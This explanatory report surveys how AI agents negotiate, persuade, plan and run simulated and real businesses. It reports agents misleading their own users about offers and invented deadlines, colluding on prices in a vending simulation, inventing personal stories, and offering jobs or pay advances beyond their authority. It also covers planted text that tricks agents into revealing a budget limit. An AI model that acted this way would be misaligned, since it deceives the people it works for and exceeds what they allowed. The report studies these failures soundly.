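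The random assignment allows a fair comparison of the two models. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was equal to 12% or 13% of it. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Some of the advantage may come from finding keener buyers rather than haggling, since the price comparison covers only deals that happened.

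Participants hardly noticed the difference between the models. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. A score around 4 means the deal was fair to both sides, though Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, a Swedish news report, treats it as a mediocre grade. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. By then they had seen the results of all four markets, which is more than a real customer would see. But the goods they ended up with also differed between markets, and whether they got the bike probably mattered more to them than a couple of dollars.

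### Telling an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told them to open with low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the selling price or the buying price. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher asking prices.

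This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, but the published p-value implies a margin of error of almost $4 either way. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers $3 per item, more than Opus did, without showing up in the results.

Other experiments suggest that instructions matter. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain test, the patience setting mattered more than the choice of model, though the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies had an effect. A precise instruction about when to concede may help where "negotiate hard" is too vague.

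### What the office market left out

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes Claude. They were trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they had little reason to cheat. A caterer who had to pay rent would probably bargain harder than someone selling things they no longer wanted.

The agents also made mistakes that a person would have caught. One bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with an employee's dog, said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model had slipped into playing a person online. The invented move did no harm, but a supplier who hears that the office is relocating might reprice the whole contract. Anthropic ran these agents without human sign-off and says it doesn't think people should deploy them that way.

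### Out-arguing debate champions

Bargaining involves some persuasion, and the evidence for AI's ability to persuade is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. They rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

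The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points.

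In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI provides. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

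An agent that can do this could probably make a good case to a caterer for a discount on eighty lunches a day. But the participants in these experiments had little to lose by agreeing, since they gave up nothing by changing an opinion and the £1 was a gift. The AI had no limit to hide and no concessions to make, so the study can't show whether it would have stopped arguing and accepted $14.75 at the right time. A caterer also knows her own costs, so a wrong figure is less likely to persuade her. Much of the agent's advantage may disappear on the phone, where it can't deliver 300 words in a second, although Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. They also acknowledge that experienced negotiators might do better than debaters and canvassers.

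In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### The cost of being labelled an AI

People may also bargain differently when they know the other side is a machine. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, isolated this effect by labelling each opponent "Human" or "AI" on screen, although all of them were people. The 2,234 participants split 12 points in groups of three over ten rounds, with a cash bonus that depended on one of the rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave out the third.

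In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round than players labelled "Human" (£0.73 compared with £0.88). Other players left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms when they were included. For example, when players labelled "Human" faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "Human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

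It was also about the same size when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person. An office can't count on sympathy for the eighty people behind its agent, and in many places the law will require the agent to identify itself as an AI. But a caterer answering a price enquiry is in a different position from strangers playing a three-way game, and she may care more about the contract than about who is asking. Pactum, whose software negotiates with suppliers for large firms, claims that 90% of suppliers called it the easiest negotiation they had ever had, though a negotiation that is easy for the supplier may not be good for the buyer.

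### What companies report

Automated purchasing is older than ChatGPT. Fortune (2021) reported that Pactum was negotiating with suppliers for Walmart, and that one of Pactum's founders claimed gains of 2.8% to 6.8% per deal.

The table gives some later figures. The first two rows come from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, which reports research by Remko van Hoek and Mary Lacity on companies that automate negotiations. The rest are vendors' claims. BriefGlance's *Pactum's AI Agent Aims to Automate and Revolutionize Procurement Workflows* (2026) and FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* repeat two of them from company announcements, and Vertice (2026) published its own.

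| Buyer or vendor | What was negotiated | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | $1 billion of spending a year | 7–8% saved | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Walmart International | over $7 billion of spending | 5% or more | MIT Sloan Management Review |
| Pactum | purchase requests | median of 2–5% | BriefGlance |
| Project44 | freight | 4.1% lower spending | FreightWaves |
| Vertice | over 4,000 software deals | 18% saved on average | Vertice |

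The gains for Maersk and Walmart are the most informative because they are measured against manual negotiations. But companies choose which purchases to automate, and may choose those where suppliers already compete hardest. None of the companies in the table reports randomly assigning suppliers to a person or a machine, as Anthropic did with its two models.

The percentage saved also depends on the starting price. If a software vendor asks for 20% more than last year and then settles for the old price, the buyer has "saved" 17% but pays the same as last year. Vertice's examples seem to use different starting prices. In one, the customer paid 11.8% less than the year before, while in another the 21.3% saving appears to be a discount from the vendor's offer.

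For many purchases, the alternative to an agent is no negotiation at all, according to an interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026). Large firms have thousands of small suppliers and too few buyers to bargain with them, though important suppliers and major contracts still need people. An agent that gets 3% off a price nobody would otherwise have negotiated is useful even if it bargains badly.

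Many of these systems also have less freedom than the agent in the catering example. Maersk's savings come from several kinds of automated negotiation. Human Progress' *Contract Negotiation Bots Could Soon Be on Both Sides of the Table* explains that Pactum's language models analyse purchase requests but don't write new contract clauses. This limit may be why Pactum's claimed gain per deal hasn't grown since 2021, even though language models have improved enormously. However, the 2021 figure and the later one may not measure quite the same thing.

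### Bargaining on someone else's behalf

An agent has to learn what its principal wants before it can bargain on their behalf, and the snowboard example suggests that a ten-minute interview can miss relevant information. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to keep the principal involved, using 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. In one condition, the agent got a written description of its user's preferences. In another, it had to ask the user, played by a language model, who could answer questions during the bargaining and had to approve the final deal.

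The side with a user available earned 13.7% more on average. A user who answered questions only at the start produced about half that gain, and one who gave only replies like "I'll leave it to you" produced none. The benefit was largest in a simple game about the price of one item and absent in the two games where the sides divided several kinds of goods. In the caterer example, this suggests that an office manager who answers a few questions along the way gets a better price than one who writes careful instructions and then goes into meetings.

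But in 14.3% of these negotiations, the agent misled or pressured its own user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the actual offer was $48. Others invented deadlines or claimed to have sent counteroffers they hadn't. Another language model identified these cases, so the rate is approximate. The finding still weakens the approval claim, because an office manager who approves a deal from the agent's summary may be approving something the caterer never offered. She would be safer taking a minute to read the caterer's own written quote.

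Some of what a principal wants is too obvious to mention. The office manager, for example, probably wouldn't think to specify that the new caterer should still be in business in September. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* relays a hypothetical case in which an agent follows its instructions to squeeze suppliers and causes a critical one to collapse.

The agent also has to keep its principal's limit secret. In Project Deal, one buyer's agent announced in its first post that it had "up to $100" to spend on a bike. All participants had the same budget, so this revealed little, but an agent that said "we can go up to $15 a head" would cost the office money. An agent can also reveal its limit by seeming eager or conceding quickly. A firm could test its own agent with the method in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), in which a buyer's agent shops for headphones under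 orders to keep its budget confidential. Another model then reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer would pay.

An agent can stay within its authority more easily if someone has defined it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a simulated sale in which an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone, although the buyer had hoped to spend $500. The agent did get a discount on the usual $1,000, and a hoped-for price is a vaguer instruction than a maximum. According to Realtid, the founder of an automation company told CBS News that a customer's agent had booked a $30,000 speaking slot in Davos that the customer couldn't afford.

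Companies limit what an agent may agree to. Project44's customers can set maximum rates and a list of eligible carriers, or have the agent only make recommendations. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a person at Maersk approves each final agreement, while Walmart lets its system settle restocking terms for cheap, frequently purchased goods without approval. It adds that the company is responsible for the software's mistakes. Consumer agents can work the same way. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s Grok Bot is picking up the phone now* (2026) describes one that haggled down a Comcast bill and then waited for its user's approval.

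Finally, an agent has to ignore text planted to mislead it, which some older models failed to do in Microsoft's simulated market. Project Deal didn't test this, though Anthropic names it as a risk once agents deal with companies instead of colleagues. A dishonest caterer could hide an instruction in its quote for the agent to confirm its maximum price.

One defence is to keep the real limit from the agent. The harness could give it a limit of $14.50 and store the real figure of $15 in a separate program that the agent can't read. The agent then couldn't leak the real limit, but it would have to ask the office manager before accepting B's $14.75.

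## Can agents plan and run a simulated business for months?

A good price from caterer B is worth little if the agent schedules the tasting after the notice deadline. Several tests measure whether agents can make a workable plan and keep it going for months. The best agents can now keep a simulated business running for a year or longer, and some make a lot of money. But they are far from reliable. In one simulator, a model earned over $10 million in one run and went bankrupt in two others, and a simple set of fixed rules beat every agent.

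### Plans with many parts

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning with 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. In the travel tasks, the agent must search several databases and produce a minute-by-minute schedule for each day, with transport, hotels, meals and costs. In the shopping tasks, it must fill a cart with the products the user wants, within a budget and with the right coupons. The agent finds some obstacles, such as a museum closed on the planned day, only if it looks for them.

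GPT-5.2, the best model, filled the cart correctly in 54% of the shopping tasks but produced a fully correct travel plan only 35% of the time. It did much better on the separate parts of a plan. It averaged 88.5% on the eight aspects of feasibility that Zhang and colleagues check, such as opening hours and travel times, and met all of the user's personal requests in 83.3% of the travel tasks. If errors in these nine areas were independent, 31% of its plans would be fully correct (0.885⁸ × 0.833), close to the actual 35%.

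So most of the failed plans probably contained only one or two kinds of error. That is enough to support the approval claim if a person can spot the errors quickly, but an unsupervised agent would act on them, for example by sending the traveller to the closed museum.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's average over both kinds of task fell from 44.6% to 4.5%. The models tested are all about a year old or older, so current ones may do considerably better.

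### How long will it take?

A plan also needs estimates of how long each step takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or a summary. GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's was almost four times too long. On six longer tasks with tools, estimates were off by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-4o's estimate after finishing was 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

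This happens because a model receives text and has no clock. Its training data covers how long people take to write a program, but nothing in its prompt shows how fast its own hardware runs. This matters little for the lunch job, because a harness can easily time each step and report the time to the model. The agent needs to know how long people will take, and Garikaparthi didn't test that.

### Four simulated businesses

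Four simulators test planning over much longer periods by having an agent run a business. The business is a start-up that does contract work in *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a software company in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), and a football club in *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). In Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, it is a vending machine business, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

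| Simulator | Simulated time | Best agent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 1 year | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million on average | $200,000 at the start |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Claude Fable 5, $12.6 million in its best run | $15.8 million with fixed rules |
| FM-Bench | 20 years | Claude Fable 5, 90.9 points on average | 74.6 points for the best human |
| Vending-Bench | 1 year | Claude Opus 5, $11,182 on average (competitive version) | about $63,000, estimated for a strong human strategy |

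Opus 4.6 completed a simulated year of YC-Bench in about 70 minutes. But a run still involves hundreds or thousands of decisions, too many for the model to keep the whole history in its prompt. YC-Bench keeps only the last 20 turns, CEO-Bench clears the history every simulated week, and FM-Bench starts a new conversation at every decision point, so the agent has to write notes for itself.

### Clients who cheat

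In YC-Bench, the agent chooses contracts, assigns eight employees to them and pays monthly salaries. About a third of the clients cheat by at least tripling the work after the agent accepts a job, without extending the deadline.

Suppose the eight employees each complete 5 units of work an hour, and a job of 1,200 units is due in 72 working hours. Together they need 30 hours. If the client cheats and the work triples, they need 90 hours and miss the deadline, and the company pays a penalty of 35% of the fee. The agent can also cause missed deadlines itself by dividing the same people among seven such jobs, since each job then takes 210 hours.

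Seven of the 12 models finished the year with less than the initial $200,000 on average. In two-thirds of all runs, the model wrote no notes about which clients to avoid. The three best models wrote such notes and rarely accepted jobs from cheating clients. They also concentrated on one or two honest clients, whose later jobs required up to half as much work.

He and colleagues call note-taking the strongest predictor of success. But agents could also look up how often they had succeeded with each client, and were instructed to do so. So an agent that kept accepting jobs from a cheating client may have failed to check this record rather than forgotten the cheating.

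Claude Sonnet 4.6 took notes more often than GLM-5, which came second, but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one of them, it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether a job could meet its deadline and a rule to do one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them, and it averaged seven at once over the whole run. The instructions were partly responsible, since they advised agents to run several jobs concurrently when possible. Opus 4.6 found out that this was bad advice and stopped following it.

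Gemini 3 Flash hardly planned. It repeatedly accepted a job, assigned everybody to it and waited, and it ended with $394,000 on average, more than most of the other models. This constant activity worked better than devising a good strategy and not following it.

### A company that fixed rules run better

CEO-Bench is harder. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it must infer both from sales records, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. Money spent on quality may take weeks to bring in revenue, and competitors copy improvements.

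Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more money than they started with: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in its best run and went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two. Since all runs used the same random seed, most of that difference presumably comes from the model's own decisions. Chen and colleagues rank models by their best run, so GPT-5.6 Sol's two bankruptcies don't lower its rank.

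The simple fixed rules that beat every agent keep prices constant, focus advertising and development on a few groups of customers, and adjust computing capacity to recent use. The comparison favors the rules, because the researchers chose the best version after trying many settings in the simulator, whereas an agent started each run without knowing what had worked before. Still, a steady strategy could make $15.8 million, and no agent found one as good.

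The better models more accurately predicted their cash balance four weeks ahead, spent more of their advertising budget on the channels that worked, and planned for several possible futures. Fable 5 kept changing its approach until late in the run, while Opus 4.8 became passive once it had built up some cash.

Even when the simulation was shortened to 50 days, no model finished with more money than it started with. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents are also weak at coordinating decisions towards a short-term goal. But it may just be hard to earn back an investment in 50 days when revenue comes late.

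### Twenty football seasons

In FM-Bench, the agent buys and sells players, negotiates contracts, builds facilities and picks the team for 20 years. A player's true ability stays hidden, and scouts' reports are biased. The club's board can fire the agent, though it gets up to three restarts, each of which lowers its score. For a club that does reasonably well and completes all 20 years, the score is

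score = 18 ln(1 + *H*/60) + 10 ln(1 + *V*/40) + 6 ln(1 + *M*/80)

*H* counts honours, with 100 points for a league title. *V* is the club's gain in value after inflation, and *M* is the value of the squad, both in millions. Because of the logarithms, early successes count most, with a first title adding about 18 points to the score and a tenth less than 2.

All 15 models reached the end of the 20 years in all three of their runs. Fable 5 averaged 90.9 points, compared with 95.5 for a script that could read the hidden information. Wang and colleagues describe this as about 95% of the script's score, but the logarithms in the score make the gap look small. If the gap came entirely from *V*, the script's club would have gained about 60% more value.

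A hand-written script that couldn't see the hidden information averaged 17.1 points, less than any of the models. CEO-Bench, where the researchers had searched for good settings, found the opposite. Whether agents beat simple rules depends a lot on how much effort went into the rules.

Six people also played. Four kept getting fired until they ran out of restarts, and the best scored 74.6, which would rank near the bottom among the models. None of the six had played before, so we don't yet know how the agents compare with an experienced manager. The agents in these runs were also new to the game, but they don't get tired or bored during 400 rounds of paperwork.

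In a separate run, the 15 models managed rival clubs in the same league. Fable 5 ranked first again, with 76.3 points, but Kimi K2.6 dropped from second place to ninth and two models were permanently fired. Ten models won the title at least once. An early lead tended to grow against fixed opponents, but in this run rival models outbid the leader for its players. This was only one run, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

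### A year of vending

The vending business is the simplest of the four, but a run takes about 2,000 turns. The other benchmarks on an Andon Labs slide published by AI Engineer (2026) take 175 or fewer. The agent orders stock, sets prices and bargains with suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

The most recent result comes from a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other. Opus 5 had the highest average year-end balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates for a strong human strategy. Andon Labs calculated that figure without having a person play, and it applies to the version without competitors, so the true gap may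 be smaller.

The three agents also began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In many countries it is illegal for real shops to agree on a minimum price, so an agent can earn money in a simulator in ways that would get the person or company it works for into serious legal trouble.

Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because the model may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In CEO-Bench, formulas determine almost everything the customers do.

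### Good notes that agents ignore

Agents often fail to act on their own notes. In FM-Bench's shared league, Opus 4.8 wrote in year 10 that it should spend its idle cash on better players. In year 19, it wrote that its reserves counted for less in the score and that it should spend them on young players. It finished with about 2.1 billion unspent. In YC-Bench, Grok 4.20 noted that it was about to run out of money, then accepted a job from a client it had never succeeded with.

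The agents ignored notes that were already in the prompt, so better memory wouldn't have helped. The harness could instead enforce the notes, for example by blocking any job from a client on the agent's own blacklist, or by stopping an agent from giving notice to the old caterer until B has signed.

The style of the notes seems to matter less. In FM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never deleted anything, so its current plans were buried in years of history, while Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote nearly everything each season. Wang and colleagues treat these as opposite mistakes. Fable 5 fell between them, but so did Claude Haiku 4.5, which came last, and GPT-5.6 Sol still came fourth.

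### Prices, cash and changes of plan

Agents were poor at learning hidden prices. In FM-Bench, they needed a median of 30 offers for each player they signed. Fable 5 needed 9 and Gemini 3.5 Flash needed 73, while the script with access to the hidden information needed one. Each rejected offer raised the price the seller wanted. TERMS-Bench found a similar weakness in single negotiations, where agents' estimates of the other side didn't improve from round to round.

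The best agents did better in CEO-Bench, where they could analyse thousands of sales to find out which advertising worked. In the lunch job they had only a few refusals to learn from, and they may be better at learning from a large database.

What counts as good cash management depends on the simulator. In FM-Bench, models that let money sit idle scored lower, partly because the score counts cash above three years' wages at only 30% of its value. In CEO-Bench, running out of money ends the run, yet the three models that never went bankrupt all finished with less than half their starting cash. Claude Opus 4.7 became cautious early, kept cutting its spending and ended its best run with $71,000.

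The most successful agents kept a long-term plan and revised it. Over 20 years in the shared league, Fable 5 made 91 transfer offers under one continuing strategy. Gemini 3 Flash made 452 and started over at each crisis. It led the table in year 5 but finished 13th. Fable 5 also prepared early for foreseeable events. In its solo runs, it typically opened contract renewals 18 months before a player's contract expired, while Opus 4.8 waited until 10 months before. Higher-scoring models generally renewed earlier, though with only 15 models the correlation (0.45) could be due to chance.

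### How much a simulator can show

Simulators can repeat the same situation with a different agent, which is nearly impossible with a real project. They also show effects that short tests miss. In one FM-Bench world, the ranking after five years barely correlated with the final ranking (0.19), and the model that led after ten years finished 12th.

But the scores depend heavily on the harness. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 did worse in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Codex than in the researchers' minimal harness. Chen and colleagues suspect that the instructions in those products are too focused on programming. In YC-Bench, GPT-5.4 Mini ended with more than twice as much money when it kept 30 turns of history instead of 20, but GPT-5.4 did worse with the longer history.

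*FromPitch2Board* (Zang, 2026), another football simulator, directly compares the effects of the model and the harness. When four models did the manager's full job, their results differed by up to 0.68 standard deviations. Switching only the harness changed a model's result by up to 0.48.

YC-Bench's biggest omission is other people. Its eight employees never quit, argue or misunderstand an instruction, and the agent can look up exactly how fast each one works. Agents had all the numbers they needed, but still regularly gave employees more work than they could finish. An agent that has to guess how busy six committee members are would probably make more such mistakes, but the members could also tell it that its plan is unrealistic.

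*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), whose benchmark is also called CEO-Bench, adds four simulated advisers from different parts of a company who disagree about how to divide its resources. The five models it tested almost always produced valid plans, but their decisions became more cautious and moderate the more deeply they engaged with the conflicting advice. Such an agent, working for a divided lunch committee, might choose the caterer nobody objects to even if most of the office would prefer another one.

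## How do agents perform on real projects?

Simulators leave out parts of real business, such as employees who turn up late and customers who lie to get free snacks. Agents that run real shops still regularly need people to step in, although the best-documented one went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks. Progress has been much faster on freelance projects that involve no contact with the client. The share of these projects that the best agent completed acceptably rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

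### Snacks and tungsten cubes

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and took requests from staff on Slack. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the fridge and, without the agent knowing, also acted as its wholesaler.

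Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused orders for dangerous ones, but it was bad at making money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

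Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The agents in the simulated businesses also had trouble following rules they had written.

At the end of March, Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know why. It concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop, but that better tools and instructions could probably fix many of its failures.

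### What ended the losses

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes the business after Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later Sonnet 4.5, replaced the old model. Claudius also got a customer database, could always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

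Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so the shop may have become profitable despite its manager. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

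We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept changing the setup and never ran an unchanged shop alongside it. The customers' behavior changed too, as employees gradually got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agent, and they talked it into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

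Some of the remaining mistakes were about law and authority. An engineer asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large amount of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security job at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was below California's minimum wage.

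People also had to approve every purchase, because Anthropic didn't give Claudius a way to pay. The improved shop therefore supports the approval claim at most.

### A shop with employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna got $100,000, a payment card and instructions to make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, hired the staff and now plans their shifts. Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month in rent, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report.

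Luna has not made a profit. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, spent about as much on the AI model, and had just over $60,000 left. Entrepreneur reports a $62,000 loss after four months, so one of the two may have confused the money lost with the money left. Either way, sales of about $4,000 a month don't cover the rent. A human manager might also have struggled in that location, and Andon Labs has no human-run shop for comparison.

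Luna is an extremely lenient boss. It approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left nobody to open the shop. It responded to 27 late arrivals with messages like "no stress". It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel and offered another a pay advance through a payment account it didn't have. "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation," Kaia Rivera, an employee, told the New York Times.

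In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people did much of the managing, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and then reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company had also stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment rules, and its staff still approve significant purchases, as Moneywise notes.

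Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini. The café sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink in its first few weeks, but less than $5,000 of its original budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Anyone familiar with the kitchen would have avoided these mistakes, but Mona has never been in a kitchen and depends on the baristas for information it doesn't ask for.

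### Freelance work that a client would accept

Shops make good case studies, but they can't show how often agents succeed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* measures this on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three experts then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

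The July 2026 results below come from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's two developers. The November results come from *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen.

| Agent or model | In the ranking by | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
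| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The record for projects completed has doubled about every three months, but the latest jump depends on a single model. The second-best model completes only about half as many.

Some of the growth also comes from better harnesses and bigger budgets. In the first tests, an agent could spend at most $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent now reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the budget runs out. This is a fair test of what agents can do, but a firm that spends $150 to replace a $200 freelancer saves little,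 especially if somebody still has to check the result.

Checking the results is hard, too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human experts accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator and didn't show the crude 3D model GPT-5.5 had built. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around in it, which current agents do badly.

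METR's time horizon doesn't suit these projects because it relies on agents succeeding less often at tasks that take people longer. On these projects, the agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly as the work gets longer for people. The kind of work seems to matter much more than its length. A professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the agents tested still can't, while a model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

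The index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with a client, such as customer service and tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as their scores on such benchmarks rise. But they find the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that agents can do whole jobs. A freelance ring designer may first have to find out that the client dislikes the stone she asked for, whereas the briefs in the index already contain what the agent needs to know.

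### Nearly finished work

Scores on office tasks vary widely between benchmarks, even for the same model. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. At its launch in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the expert in about 48% of tasks. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2, but the same model scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

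Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so strict standards alone can't explain the gap. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or slides, which language models are good at producing. The freelance projects often need several files that fit together, such as a floor plan and a 3D model of the same house.

GPT-5.2 also averaged 56.5% on *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 138 tasks in programming, research and tool use. The benchmark gives partial credit, so an agent that meets six of ten criteria scores 60%, which counts as a pass. If the agent scores lower, a simulated user tells it which criteria it missed and why, and it can try again. A real client might accept a report that meets six of ten criteria but reject a catering contract that does the same.

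OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on 108 computer workflows, and in June 2026 agents fully completed 20.6% of them. Small errors add up here, as they did in *DeepPlanning*. For example, if each workflow had 20 requirements and an agent had an independent 92.4% chance of meeting each one, it would fully complete 20.6% of the workflows (0.924²⁰) but earn 92.4% in partial credit. An agent that met every requirement in a fifth of the workflows and none in the rest would score about 20% on both full completion and partial credit.

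A large gap between the two scores therefore means that an agent often comes close to completing the task, but this helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A caterer will ask about a missing delivery address, but the office may not discover a wrong notice date until the old contract renews. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the company's newer model sets a new standard in computer use, so the rate of full completion has probably risen since June.

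### Half a million lines in 11 days

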